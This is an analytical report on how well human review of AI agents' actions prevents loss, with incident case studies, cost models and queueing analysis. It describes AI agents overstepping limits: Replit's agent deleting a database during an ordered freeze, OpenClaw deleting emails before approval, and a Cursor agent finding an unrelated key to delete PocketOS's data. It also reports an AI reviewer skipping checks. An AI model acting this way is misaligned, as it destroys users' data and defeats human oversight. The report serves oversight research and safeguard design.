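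There is little direct evidence that sending reviewers fewer requests helps. Yan's participants did no better when a model reduced their decisions from 18 to ten. But 18 decisions are unlikely to tire anyone, and harmful actions were already common, so the study was a poor test of whether fewer requests would help a developer who gets hundreds. Anthropic's trial suggests that fewer requests would not be enough, because testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

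Several ways of making people search more carefully have failed in the laboratory. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that the prevalence effect persists when people have to wait before answering and when an eye tracker shows them which parts of an image they haven't looked at. Greying out the "approve" button for a few seconds may therefore achieve little. Fleck and Mitroff's result suggests putting the delay after the click instead, for example by holding an approved email for 30 seconds so that the reviewer can cancel it. This would let reviewers undo hasty clicks, but it wouldn't help if they never understood the danger.

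Having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation is a promising remedy for automation bias. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which this made trainee teachers less likely to follow bad advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports a series of face-matching experiments, calls the wider evidence for this approach preliminary.

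For payments, a company could have a clerk enter the expected amount and recipient before seeing the agent's proposal, and software could flag any difference. The same check would have exposed the Citigroup error if the trader had entered the intended total separately. The check is much less practical for shell commands, because a user who asks an agent to fix a bug usually doesn't know which commands the agent will need.

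Planted errors can improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had students search screens of letters for a rare target, and mixed in extra screens that contained a known target. After each planted target, the software showed the student where it was. In the experiment with eye tracking, students found 75.6% of real targets with the planted screens, up from 68.0% without them, and false alarms did not rise significantly. A further experiment indicated that the planted targets worked by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback alone.

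When students looked for two kinds of target and the researchers planted only one, the students got better at finding that kind but not the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at letters resembling the targets the researchers planted most often and did not examine more of the screen, which may explain the difference. A company that plants only destructive commands may therefore make its reviewers no better at spotting data leaks.

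This effect also requires many planted errors. In the eye-tracking experiment, the researchers planted one for every three real screens. At that rate, a reviewer with 200 real requests a day would also get about 67 fake ones, and the added fatigue could easily outweigh the benefit.

Other remedies have had mixed results. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

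It takes far fewer planted errors to measure reviewers' performance than to improve it. If a team stops 60 of 100 planted errors, its catch rate for that kind of error is probably between about 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to show whether review is a useful safeguard or a formality. A team of ten could reach 100 in ten weeks if each member got one a week. Many countries require a similar system at airports, where software adds fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and screeners who miss too many have to retrain. Planted errors are therefore the most practical tool here, even if they turn out not to improve reviewers' attention.

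### Proposals without test results

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends capping each reviewer's workload based on how risky the requests are. The company would track how long requests wait, how quickly reviewers answer and how many planted errors they catch. If the workload exceeded the cap, the company would slow the agents down, pause less important ones or add reviewers.

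They don't say what the cap should be, and no single number would suit both one-line payments and long scripts. A company could compare catch rates at different workloads and set its cap below the point where they start to fall. Reid and colleagues suggest a related test comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what they catch given plenty of time. A large gap would mean a cap could help. If reviewers miss just as much with plenty of time, they need better information or different skills, and a cap would only make review more expensive.

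*Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts state whether the user can undo an action and how, with stronger warnings when they can't. This would direct attention to the requests where a mistake would do the most harm, but only if the software correctly identifies which actions are reversible. A deletion is easy to undo if a recent backup exists and works, but the agent may not have checked this.

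The study also warns against software that learns from past approvals which actions to allow automatically. If someone clicked "approve" 200 times because they were too tired to pay attention, the software would permanently allow similar actions without review.

Its last proposal is a prompt that lets users choose between refusing one command and ruling out the whole approach. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on in another way, leaving the interviewee unsure whether it was still staying within the limits. Someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file, for example, may also want to forbid anything else that requires the password. This choice could make reviewers' refusals more effective, though it wouldn't help them notice more harmful actions.

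## Which losses never reach a reviewer in time

Even a perfect reviewer can't prevent harm when an agent acts without asking or asks too late. Suppose 40% of a company's expected loss comes from actions that reach a reviewer in time, and reviewers prevent 60% of that portion. Review then removes 24% of the total expected loss. Perfect reviewers would raise that to 40%. Keeping the same reviewers but doubling the portion that reaches them in time to 80% would raise it to 48%.

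Harmful actions escape review in four main ways:

- No review step exists. The agent sends its request to a service that carries out whatever a valid key permits.
- The user has switched review off, either entirely or for certain commands.
- The agent has an instruction to ask first, but no software enforces it.
- The harm happens faster than anyone can respond.

Several of these gaps can exist at once. In a harmful sequence of harmless-looking actions, by contrast, a reviewer sees each step and could refuse it.

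### How many Claude Code users had turned prompts off

In mid-2026, shortly before auto mode became the default, Anthropic found that 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Of active command-line users, 49.5% had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

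Many users wrote very broad allow rules. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs any code it is given, so a rule that allows Python commands also allows a script that deletes a folder or uploads a file. If both percentages refer to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect switched off review of shell commands. If they refer only to users with a rule, about a quarter of active users had done so.

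Reach can't be calculated from any of these figures. The 25% counts sessions, while the other two count users. The groups also overlap, since someone who bypasses prompts today may have written an allow rule last month, which is why the figures add up to 136.5%. And the 62% includes both people who never see a prompt and people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a command that runs tests.

Even an exact count of unreviewed sessions would not be enough to calculate reach, because reach is a share of expected loss. For example, two companies might each bypass prompts in a quarter of their sessions. If one does so only on throwaway machines that hold nothing of value, its reach could still be close to 100%. If the other does so for overnight jobs on live systems, and those jobs account for 90% of its expected loss, its reach can't exceed 10%.

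Users can also lose human review without knowing it. *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a bug report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes an approval setting that kept reverting to automated review. The user who reported it had to change the setting back at least ten times. Commands ran without the user's approval, and one deleted a database. This is one person's account, but a company that relied on its official settings to work out which actions get human review would miss a fault like this.

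### Two agents with orders to wait

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, an online programming platform, deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an app. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which prohibits any changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

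SaaStr had given the agent eleven written warnings about the freeze, all in capital letters, but Replit's platform had no way to enforce it. The agent could also reach the customers' data without review, because the app used a single database for both development and live use.

An enforced approval step would probably have saved the database, because Lemkin had firmly ordered a freeze and was unlikely to approve a deletion. Without the freeze, the same approval request might not have prevented the loss. SaaStr had assumed that the two databases were separate, so Lemkin could have approved the command believing it only cleared test data.

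As its main remedy, Replit now connects the agent's sessions to a development database separate from the one the published app uses, so a mistaken deletion during development doesn't affect live data, even if nobody notices the mistake. Replit also promised a planning-only mode, but SaaStr doubted it would enforce a freeze.

Lemkin eventually recovered the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible. If he had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent.

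The inbox deletions that Yan describes involved a similar gap. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", as Tom's Hardware reports. The agent started deleting emails anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

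The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, when the software condenses a long conversation. If so, stronger wording might not have helped, because the model no longer had the instruction.

An enforced approval step would very likely have prevented these deletions. The software would have held back every delete command until Yue approved it, regardless of how much of the conversation the agent had lost. She knew her own email and had planned to look at the suggestions, so she was well placed to judge them. The design would still matter, because a single list of proposed deletions is much easier to review than a separate prompt for each of several hundred emails. A stop button would have limited the damage if it cut off the agent's access to the mailbox instead of sending it another message.

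### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent, which ran in Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for a key that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains and did not know it also allowed deletions. The agent then deleted the volume with a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

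Futurism cautions that Crane relies heavily on the agent's explanation of what went wrong. That explanation is poor evidence of why the agent acted. But *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account of the incident for Railway, confirms the most important fact for review, that the API carried out deletions immediately and offered no way to undo them. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

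The missing review step at Railway was the most serious gap. PocketOS's written safety rules were only instructions to the model, and nine seconds was too short for anyone to intervene. Cursor may also have offered a chance to review the command. A forum thread, *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, lists three settings: run commands automatically in a sandbox, ask every time, or run everything. Crane doesn't say which one PocketOS used.

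If Cursor had asked for approval, the decision would have depended on what the reviewer understood. The command contained the word "volumeDelete", which should worry any reader, but it identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. A developer who thought the agent was working on test data might have approved it. A prompt from Railway could have been clearer, because Railway could name the volume and the live service that depended on it.

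Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message. This would have given him a chance to refuse. Requiring one for every deletion is harder, because companies also use the API for scripts that run unattended.

Railway chose a delay instead. According to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), deletions through the API can now also be undone for 48 hours. This lets people catch more deletions in time without adding any prompts, because someone who notices a deletion within two days can still reverse it. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so the delay would have been long enough. But if an agent deleted a rarely used archive at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the deletion would become final at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most staff were back at work.

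A key with fewer permissions would have blocked the deletion without human review. Crane says Railway offered no such keys. Abdelwahab says it did, but that the process for creating a key didn't make the right choice obvious.

Railway later recovered all of the data, so the lasting damage was smaller than Crane's post suggests. When he wrote it, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he had only a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings, a disruption that the later recovery could not undo.

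### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A prompt can hold back a single deletion for as long as the reviewer needs, but it can't do this for every action when a program takes thousands a second and its users need most of them to go through at once. The American trading firm Knight Capital lost a large sum this way on 1 August 2012, long before anyone used AI agents.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had made a mistake when installing new code in the system that sent its orders to the stock market. This activated an old, defective function, and the system no longer tracked when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* records that the system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

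That is about 1,500 trades a second. If the loss had built up evenly, it would have grown by about $10 million a minute, and Knight would have lost about $50 million even if someone had understood the problem and stopped the system in five minutes. Knight's staff took much longer. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that the firm kept sending orders while they looked for the fault. Its risk-monitoring tool could not automatically stop orders that exceeded the firm's limits.

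Nobody could have approved each of Knight Capital's trades, but people had earlier chances to prevent the loss. Someone could have checked the new code after it was installed. Knight's system also sent employees 97 emails about an error before the market opened. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

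A company whose agent pays thousands of invoices has to choose when to pause it for human review. A person can't usefully approve every payment, but they can check the list of recipients and the total before the first payment goes out. Software can then stop the agent if its payments exceed that total.

### The chance that an error becomes a loss

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use Knight to illustrate a framework that separates the chance of an error from the chance that automation carries it through to harm:

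Expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure, automation) × average loss when harm occurs

Approval steps, undo windows and stop buttons reduce the probability that an agent's failure leads to harm, whereas making the agent more reliable reduces the probability that it fails at all. Srivastava and Sah show that the probability that a failure leads to harm equals the probability that a failed output takes effect, provided that every failed output that takes effect causes harm. This is useful because companies can test whether their software lets a bad command through, even if they have never suffered a serious loss.

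The framework is consistent with the formula for residual loss. If review is the only safeguard and every failure would cost the same, the probability that a failure leads to harm is 1 − reach × catch rate. At the company with a reach of 40% and a catch rate of 60%, that probability is 76%.

Srivastava and Sah rate automation from 0 to 1 on three aspects: who makes the decision, how hard it is for people to override the system, and how slowly they detect failures. The highest of the three becomes the overall rating, reasoning that one weak point is enough to let harm through. An agent that has to ask for approval gets 0.5 for decisions, but its overall rating is 1 if nobody can override it. That rating seems right for Yue's agent, which didn't wait for approval and couldn't be stopped by message, but too harsh for an agent whose software enforces every approval, because people have less need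 to override it. Srivastava and Sah accept that other ways of combining the ratings are possible and need testing.

In their worked example, a lender processes 1,000 loan applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each failure that leads to harm costs $50,000. If 85% of failures lead to harm, the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. If people review every approval above $10,000 and only 15% of failures lead to harm, it loses $225,000 a month.

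The 85% and 15% are assumptions, and the 15% is very optimistic. Reviewers never see the smaller loans, so they can stop 85% of all failures only if at least 85% occur in loans above $10,000 and they miss almost none of those. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, 86.4% of failures would get through even if reviewers saw every application, which is slightly worse than the example's highly automated system.

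The analysis of Knight is also less reliable than its precise figures make it look. Srivastava and Sah put the loss at $440 million, assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm, and conclude that the installation had a 98% chance of failing. But this treats the actual loss as the expected loss, which is an average over many installations and can't be calculated from a single disaster. Knight might have installed code safely a hundred times before. Their estimate that better oversight would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million also depends on an assumed 15% chance that a failure would cause harm.

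They also acknowledge that automation may affect how often failures occur. A firm that trusts its automated system may test it less, as Knight may have done. If so, adding a review step could also change how carefully people prepare the work, for better or worse, and the two probabilities would no longer be independent.

### Why incident reports can't give a value for reach

Counting incidents in which nobody had a chance to refuse the action gives a distorted estimate of reach, because incident reports mostly leave out the losses that reviewers prevented. The Replit, PocketOS and inbox deletions all seem to be such incidents, but the estimate would be distorted even if every actual loss were reported.

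Take the first section's invented company, with a reach of 70% and a catch rate of 60%. If its agents attempt 100 equally costly harmful actions, 58 losses occur, of which reviewers approved 28 and never saw 30. Someone who studied only the losses would conclude that 52% of harm is beyond reviewers' reach, when the true figure is 30%. If the reviewers improved and stopped 63 of the 70 actions they see, only 37 losses would occur, and the unseen ones would make up 81%. Reach would appear to have fallen sharply even though it hadn't changed. In general, for equally costly actions:

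Share of losses that reviewers never saw in time = (1 − reach) ÷ (1 − reach × catch rate)

Reporting is also far from complete, and small losses are especially easy to overlook. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, the customer johanstivenrengifo reported that Railway's own agent had deleted a disk with about 400 MB of database backups when asked only to analyse a connection error. The post received no replies. By contrast, Yue's emails made her the most talked-about person at Meta for a day, according to Fortune (2026), partly because her job is to make AI safe.

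Even well-known incidents can take months to appear in a database. The AI Incident Database dates the inbox deletions to 23 February but did not add them until 18 June, and its entry lists only one news report. Companies may keep other incidents private. Anthropic has an internal log of agent misbehaviour, and outsiders know about examples from it because the company chose to publish them. In one, an agent deleted branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and in another, an agent attempted migrations on a live database.

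Some kinds of failure may also be reported more often than others. An agent that disobeys instructions is newsworthy, while a user who approved a deletion without reading it has a reason to keep quiet, so public reports could exaggerate the share of losses that never reach a reviewer. They could also understate it, because a company without a review step may not notice that an agent caused a loss.

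Insurance records might eventually be more complete, but Xu and colleagues note that no histories of settled claims for AI agents exist yet. Srivastava and Sah call for a dataset of more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, to test whether automation makes harm more likely. Researchers would also need to know how many systems were in use and how many failures people caught before any harm occurred. Aviation has a confidential reporting system that collects near misses, but most AI incident databases don't record how automated a system was.

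A company can estimate its own reach without waiting for such a dataset. It can list the consequential actions its agents can take, estimate the expected loss from each, and test whether the software pauses before the agent acts. The list has to include actions nobody meant to allow. PocketOS, for example, would have needed to know that a key for managing web domains could also delete its database.

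## What review costs in time, money and delay

Reviewing more of an agent's actions can prevent more losses, but a company pays for every review, including the many that find nothing wrong. The reviewer's time is the most visible cost, though delays and false rejections can cost more.

### Minutes, wages and false rejections

The average cost of reviewing a request is roughly:

Review cost per request = minutes × labour cost per minute + cost of waiting + false rejection rate × cost of each false rejection

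A reviewer's time costs an employer more than the wage, because the employer also pays for benefits and other overheads. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the mean wage of government staff who assess benefit claims at $24.92 an hour in 2023. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) assumes $40 an hour, including benefits, for reviewers in SNAP, the American programme that helps poor households buy food. The $80 an hour in earlier examples is better suited to a software engineer.

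Xu and colleagues assume in their underwriting model that a review costs between $20 and $220, depending on the customer. These amounts pay for a lot of time:

| Customer's work | Assumed cost of a review | Minutes at $40 an hour | Minutes at $80 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tasks | $20 | 30 | 15 |
| Customer support | $45 | 68 | 34 |
| Coding | $80 | 120 | 60 |
| Financial operations | $220 | 330 | 165 |

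The defaults are plausible for an engineer who tests a migration on a copy of the database or an accountant who traces a large payment, but they are far too high for a permission prompt. A 15-second look at a command costs about $0.33 at $80 an hour, so a company that budgeted $80 for it would overstate the cost by a factor of 240 and skip many checks worth making. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that review costs vary with the organisation and the urgency of the task, so part of the $220 may reflect delay rather than wages.

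Yan measured how long people take to answer simple requests. Participants who decided on all 18 actions spent an average of 142.1 seconds, or about eight seconds per action. At that speed, a developer who answers 200 requests a day spends 26 minutes on them, which costs $35 at $80 an hour. This excludes the time needed to resume the interrupted work.

When a model handled eight of the 18 actions, participants spent 120.0 seconds on the other ten. They saw 44% fewer prompts but spent only 16% less time, probably because the model had taken over the easy decisions.

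Participants who set standing rules spent 128.8 seconds in total, including about 31 seconds setting the rules. That was less time than participants who decided on every action spent, but the difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 46 seconds less to 21 seconds more. People set rules only once, so a second day might take them about 98 seconds. But participants who set rules also stopped less overreach, which matters more than saving a few seconds.

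False rejections could cost more than the reviewer's time. In Yan's simulation, participants who decided on every action refused 5.9% of the required ones, or about two refusals for every three people. Nobody had to redo anything, so the cost of correcting a refusal has to be assumed. At $5 each, the refusals would cost $3.25 per person, slightly more than the $3.16 that the participants' time would cost at $80 an hour.

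The effect of waiting varies even more. A user may leave a request on the screen for an hour, then answer it in eight seconds. The delay doesn't matter if nobody needs the result until tomorrow, but if a customer is waiting for a refund, it may matter more than the time spent on the review.

### How common harm must be for review to pay

The lowest prevalence at which a review prevents more loss than it costs is:

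Break-even prevalence = review cost ÷ (catch rate × average loss)

Suppose a harmful action costs $10,000. A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each request and stops 13.6% of harmful ones saves an average of $1,360 per harmful request. Each check costs $0.33, so the review pays for itself if at least one request in about 4,080 is harmful. An $80 review that stops 60% of harmful requests saves an average of $6,000 for each one, so it pays for itself if at least one request in 75 is harmful.

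| Loss from a harmful action | 15-second check, catch rate 13.6% | $80 review, catch rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 41 | Never pays |
| $10,000 | 1 in 4,080 | 1 in 75 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 408,000 | 1 in 7,500 |

These figures exclude delay and false rejections, which raise the break-even prevalence. They also compare each review only with no review. For a $10,000 loss, the quick check has the larger net benefit when fewer than about one request in 58 is harmful. Above that rate, the $80 review does better because the extra losses it prevents exceed its extra cost.

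The catch rates come from other tasks. The 13.6% is from Anthropic's testers, whose checks weren't fixed at 15 seconds, and the 60% is from Yan's participants, who took about eight seconds per action. An engineer who spends an hour reviewing a migration might do much better by running it on a copy of the data, or might just read the code and miss the fault.

Giving reviewers better information can be worth the extra time it takes. The consequence statement that Hossain and colleagues tested raised the catch rate by 31 percentage points compared with a short description, and added about 17 seconds to the median decision. At $80 an hour, those 17 seconds cost $0.38. If a harmful request would cause a $10,000 loss, the added time is worth its cost when at least one request in about 8,250 is harmful. The volunteers also refused 6 percentage points more of the harmless requests. If each of those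 refusals cost $5, the break-even rate would rise to about one in 4,600, which is still low.

### Why the best amount of review falls as the queue grows

So far, a reviewer's minute has had a fixed price. When other requests are waiting, the same minute also delays all of them. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, include this delay in a mathematical model of a team that checks AI output. Tasks arrive at random, and the team works through them as if it were a single reviewer. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the team starts on a task:

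Average wait = [u ÷ (1 − u)] × [(1 + v) ÷ 2] × average time per task

Here u is the share of the time that the team is busy, and v measures how much the time per task varies (its variance divided by the square of its average). The first factor grows very quickly as u approaches 1.

Suppose 12 requests arrive in an average hour and each takes exactly three minutes to review. The reviewer is busy 60% of the time, and a request waits 2.25 minutes on average. If each review takes four minutes, the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and the average wait rises to eight minutes. The extra minute per review adds 12 minutes of work an hour and 69 minutes of total waiting. At five minutes per review, work arrives as fast as the reviewer can do it, and the queue grows without limit.

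Bartolucci and Vivo then work out which outputs are worth checking:

Lowest risk worth checking = cost of reviewer time, including delay ÷ (effectiveness of review × loss from a missed error)

The lowest risk worth checking closely resembles the break-even prevalence, except that the cost of reviewer time rises with the queue. A busy reviewer should therefore let more outputs through unchecked and spend less time on the rest. In one illustration, risky drafts become more common, and the share of time the team is busy rises from 50% to 62%. The cost of reviewer time roughly triples, and the lowest risk worth checking rises from 11% to 33%, so reviewers skip more drafts when more of them contain errors.

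This result comes from theory with illustrative numbers, and nobody has tested it on reviewers of agents. It offers an explanation for superficial review other than fatigue or carelessness, but it does little to justify skipping review of the most dangerous actions. If a missed error did 100 times as much harm and the value of time stayed the same, the 33% threshold would fall to 0.33%. A company can also move high-stakes requests to the front of the queue.

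Skipping review can lengthen the queue too, because missed errors come back as repairs. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour of review, but 15% of outputs return for repairs, so the average is 51 minutes. But if one task arrives every two hours, the average wait is 42 minutes with AI and 33 without, because an occasional long repair holds up everything behind it. AI shortens the wait only when tasks arrive faster than about three every four hours. At that rate, the team working by hand is so busy that the time saved on the average task matters more than the occasional long repair.

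### Where to send a limited number of reviewers

Showing a reviewer where to look can make each review cheaper and more effective. Chohlas-Wood simulated this for SNAP, the food programme. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits, which could cost some of them hundreds of millions of dollars a year. One remedy is to have an experienced employee check a caseworker's decision before any money goes out. This is a form of pre-loss review, although a person rather than an agent makes the original decision.

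The simulation used federal audit records to compare several ways of choosing what to check. A statistical model can rank cases by risk of error, but the reviewer still has to find the error. An AI system can instead flag a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. Reviewers can also combine the methods by checking flagged cases first, in order of risk, and then searching the riskiest of the others.

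Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, risk ranking brought 25 below 6%, AI flags brought 19 below, and the combination brought 26 below. Where both risk ranking and the combination succeeded, risk ranking cost about seven times as much at the median. The flags weren't enough in some states because many errors can't be detected from the file. If an applicant never mentions a job, for example, the AI system has no document to compare.

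Much of the cost advantage follows from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes, that 80% of flags are real, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real ones. At $40 an hour, each correction costs about $5. Searching one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. Each correction would then cost about $13 even if every part searched contained an error, and about $133 if one in ten did.

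Real reviewers may search much faster than the simulation assumes. In a case study that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced caseworkers checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes, whereas the simulation allows 20. When Chohlas-Wood tried shorter and longer reviews and lower detection rates for the AI system, the combination still cost less than risk ranking in most of the jurisdictions where both worked. That the combination costs less is therefore more believable than the factor of seven. But no state has yet shown that AI can find these errors reliably, and the cost estimates leave out building the system and any delay for applicants. Families waiting for food benefits would bear that delay, while the state would get the savings.

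For AI agents, the closest equivalent of a flag is Hossain and colleagues' consequence statement. It could save reviewers from searching the log, as long as the company doesn't treat every unflagged action as safe.

### What skipped checks save and what they cost

Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that time saved with AI means little without a count of the errors that get through. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once but then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

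Lijo models checking as a search in which each extra minute finds fewer errors than the last. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, while a missed one wastes ten hours. Checking then saves time overall if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If 10% do, the best check lasts about 12 minutes. A reviewer who mistakenly believes the rate is only 1% would check for less than a minute. This saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but after counting the time wasted by missed errors, the company loses a net 33.5 minutes per draft.

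Lijo also tested the idea in an experiment, with AI models instead of people as the reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs written by a smaller Claude model, some with a wrong figure planted in them. It could look up any of the nine figures behind each brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so looking up all nine figures saved time overall if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

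In the most important test, 30% of the briefs were wrong. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it always looked something up and missed no errors. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times the instructions assigned to lookups and errors, skipping lookups saved 21 minutes per brief but lost 135 minutes. Warning the reviewer that the 3% rate was unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

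These minutes come from the instructions and don't measure anyone's working time. The result doesn't show that people would behave the same way, but it is still relevant to companies that use automated reviewers, since a reviewer that misjudges an agent's reliability may not check its actions at all.

AI help made consultants faster but less accurate in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo reanalyses. The task was chosen because AI handled it badly. Consultants given GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting finished in 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without AI, but only 60.0% reached the correct answer, compared with 84.5%. The time saved outweighed the extra errors only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. The consultants may have skipped checks because they trusted the model too much, or because a mistake in an experiment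 had few consequences for them.

Checking can also waste time and money. When Lijo planted no errors, the smaller model made none in 140 briefs. In a separate comparison, the reviewer looked up every figure in 20 of the smaller model's drafts and corrected nothing. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger one write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

A company can know that a check is unnecessary only after careful auditing. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in N is harmful, it needs about 3 × N audited actions in a row with no harm. The $80 review is unnecessary if fewer than one action in 75 is harmful, and showing this takes about 225 clean audits. For the 15-second check, the threshold is one in 4,080, which takes about 12,240 clean audits. If each audit takes five minutes at $80 an hour, those 12,240 audits cost over $80,000. Small teams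 may spend less by keeping the quick check than by proving that they don't need it.

### Review when output rises

If people review everything agents do, review time limits how much agents can speed up work. Lijo calculates this limit from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to grade an AI's attempt. If reviewing takes as long as grading, even an AI that worked instantly and never made mistakes would make the whole process at most 3.7 times faster.

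Reported time savings can be misleading if they leave out human review. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) reports a median processing time of 20 minutes with its AI system, compared with 120 minutes by hand. A human underwriter has to approve every recommendation. If the 20 minutes cover only the system's work and the underwriter needs, say, another 30 minutes for review, the process is 2.4 times faster, not six times.

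*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

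Human review became less common and less thorough. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the 89% also held in early 2025, the number of pull requests without human review had grown about ninefold by the end of the period.

This decline is roughly what Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts for an overloaded team, but it doesn't confirm the model because the company was also adopting new review tools. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval and merging than comparable ones by the same author. People reviewed them about as often as other pull requests and left slightly more comments on them.

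He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and AI-written pull requests were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. Perhaps much of the earlier review had found little. But these measures miss many defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain, so some of the harm may appear later. The study also covers only one company, which has generous AI budgets and let developers choose when to start using AI. He and colleagues estimate that AI adoption itself raised output by a factor of about 1.5, but they can't say how much it contributed to the rest of the doubling.

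The evidence from open-source projects is less worrying. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People continued to review about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for most of the gap.

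The time between interruptions is an even less direct measure of output, because it reflects how often people have to respond, not how much useful work gets done. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. One Nuro engineer now runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed. Comparing the output of people who chose auto mode with everyone else's wouldn't isolate its effect either, because those people may already have been more productive. At He and colleagues' company, early adopters of AI tools were producing far more pull requests than their coworkers before they started using the tools.

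## How much loss remains and who bears it

A review can be well worth its cost and still leave most of the loss. One example is the DataSync task, in which a coding agent rewrites records in a live database. Xu and colleagues calculated its expected loss of $6,453 from risk scores they assigned to the agent's actions.

### What is left after review

The table below applies three measured catch rates to that loss: 13.6% for Anthropic's paid testers, 89% for the automated reviewer in the same trial, and 59.7% (142 of 238) for the participants in Yan's study who decided on every action.

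| Catch rate | Loss left at 100% reach | At 75% reach | At 50% reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | $5,575 | $5,795 | $6,014 |
| 59.7% | $2,601 | $3,564 | $4,527 |
| 89% | $710 | $2,146 | $3,581 |
| 100% | $0 | $1,613 | $3,227 |

If the reviewer sees the migration but not the code edit before it, reach is about 75%, because the migration accounts for roughly three quarters of the estimated risk. A reviewer who never makes a mistake but has only 50% reach leaves more loss than one who sees everything and has a 59.7% catch rate.

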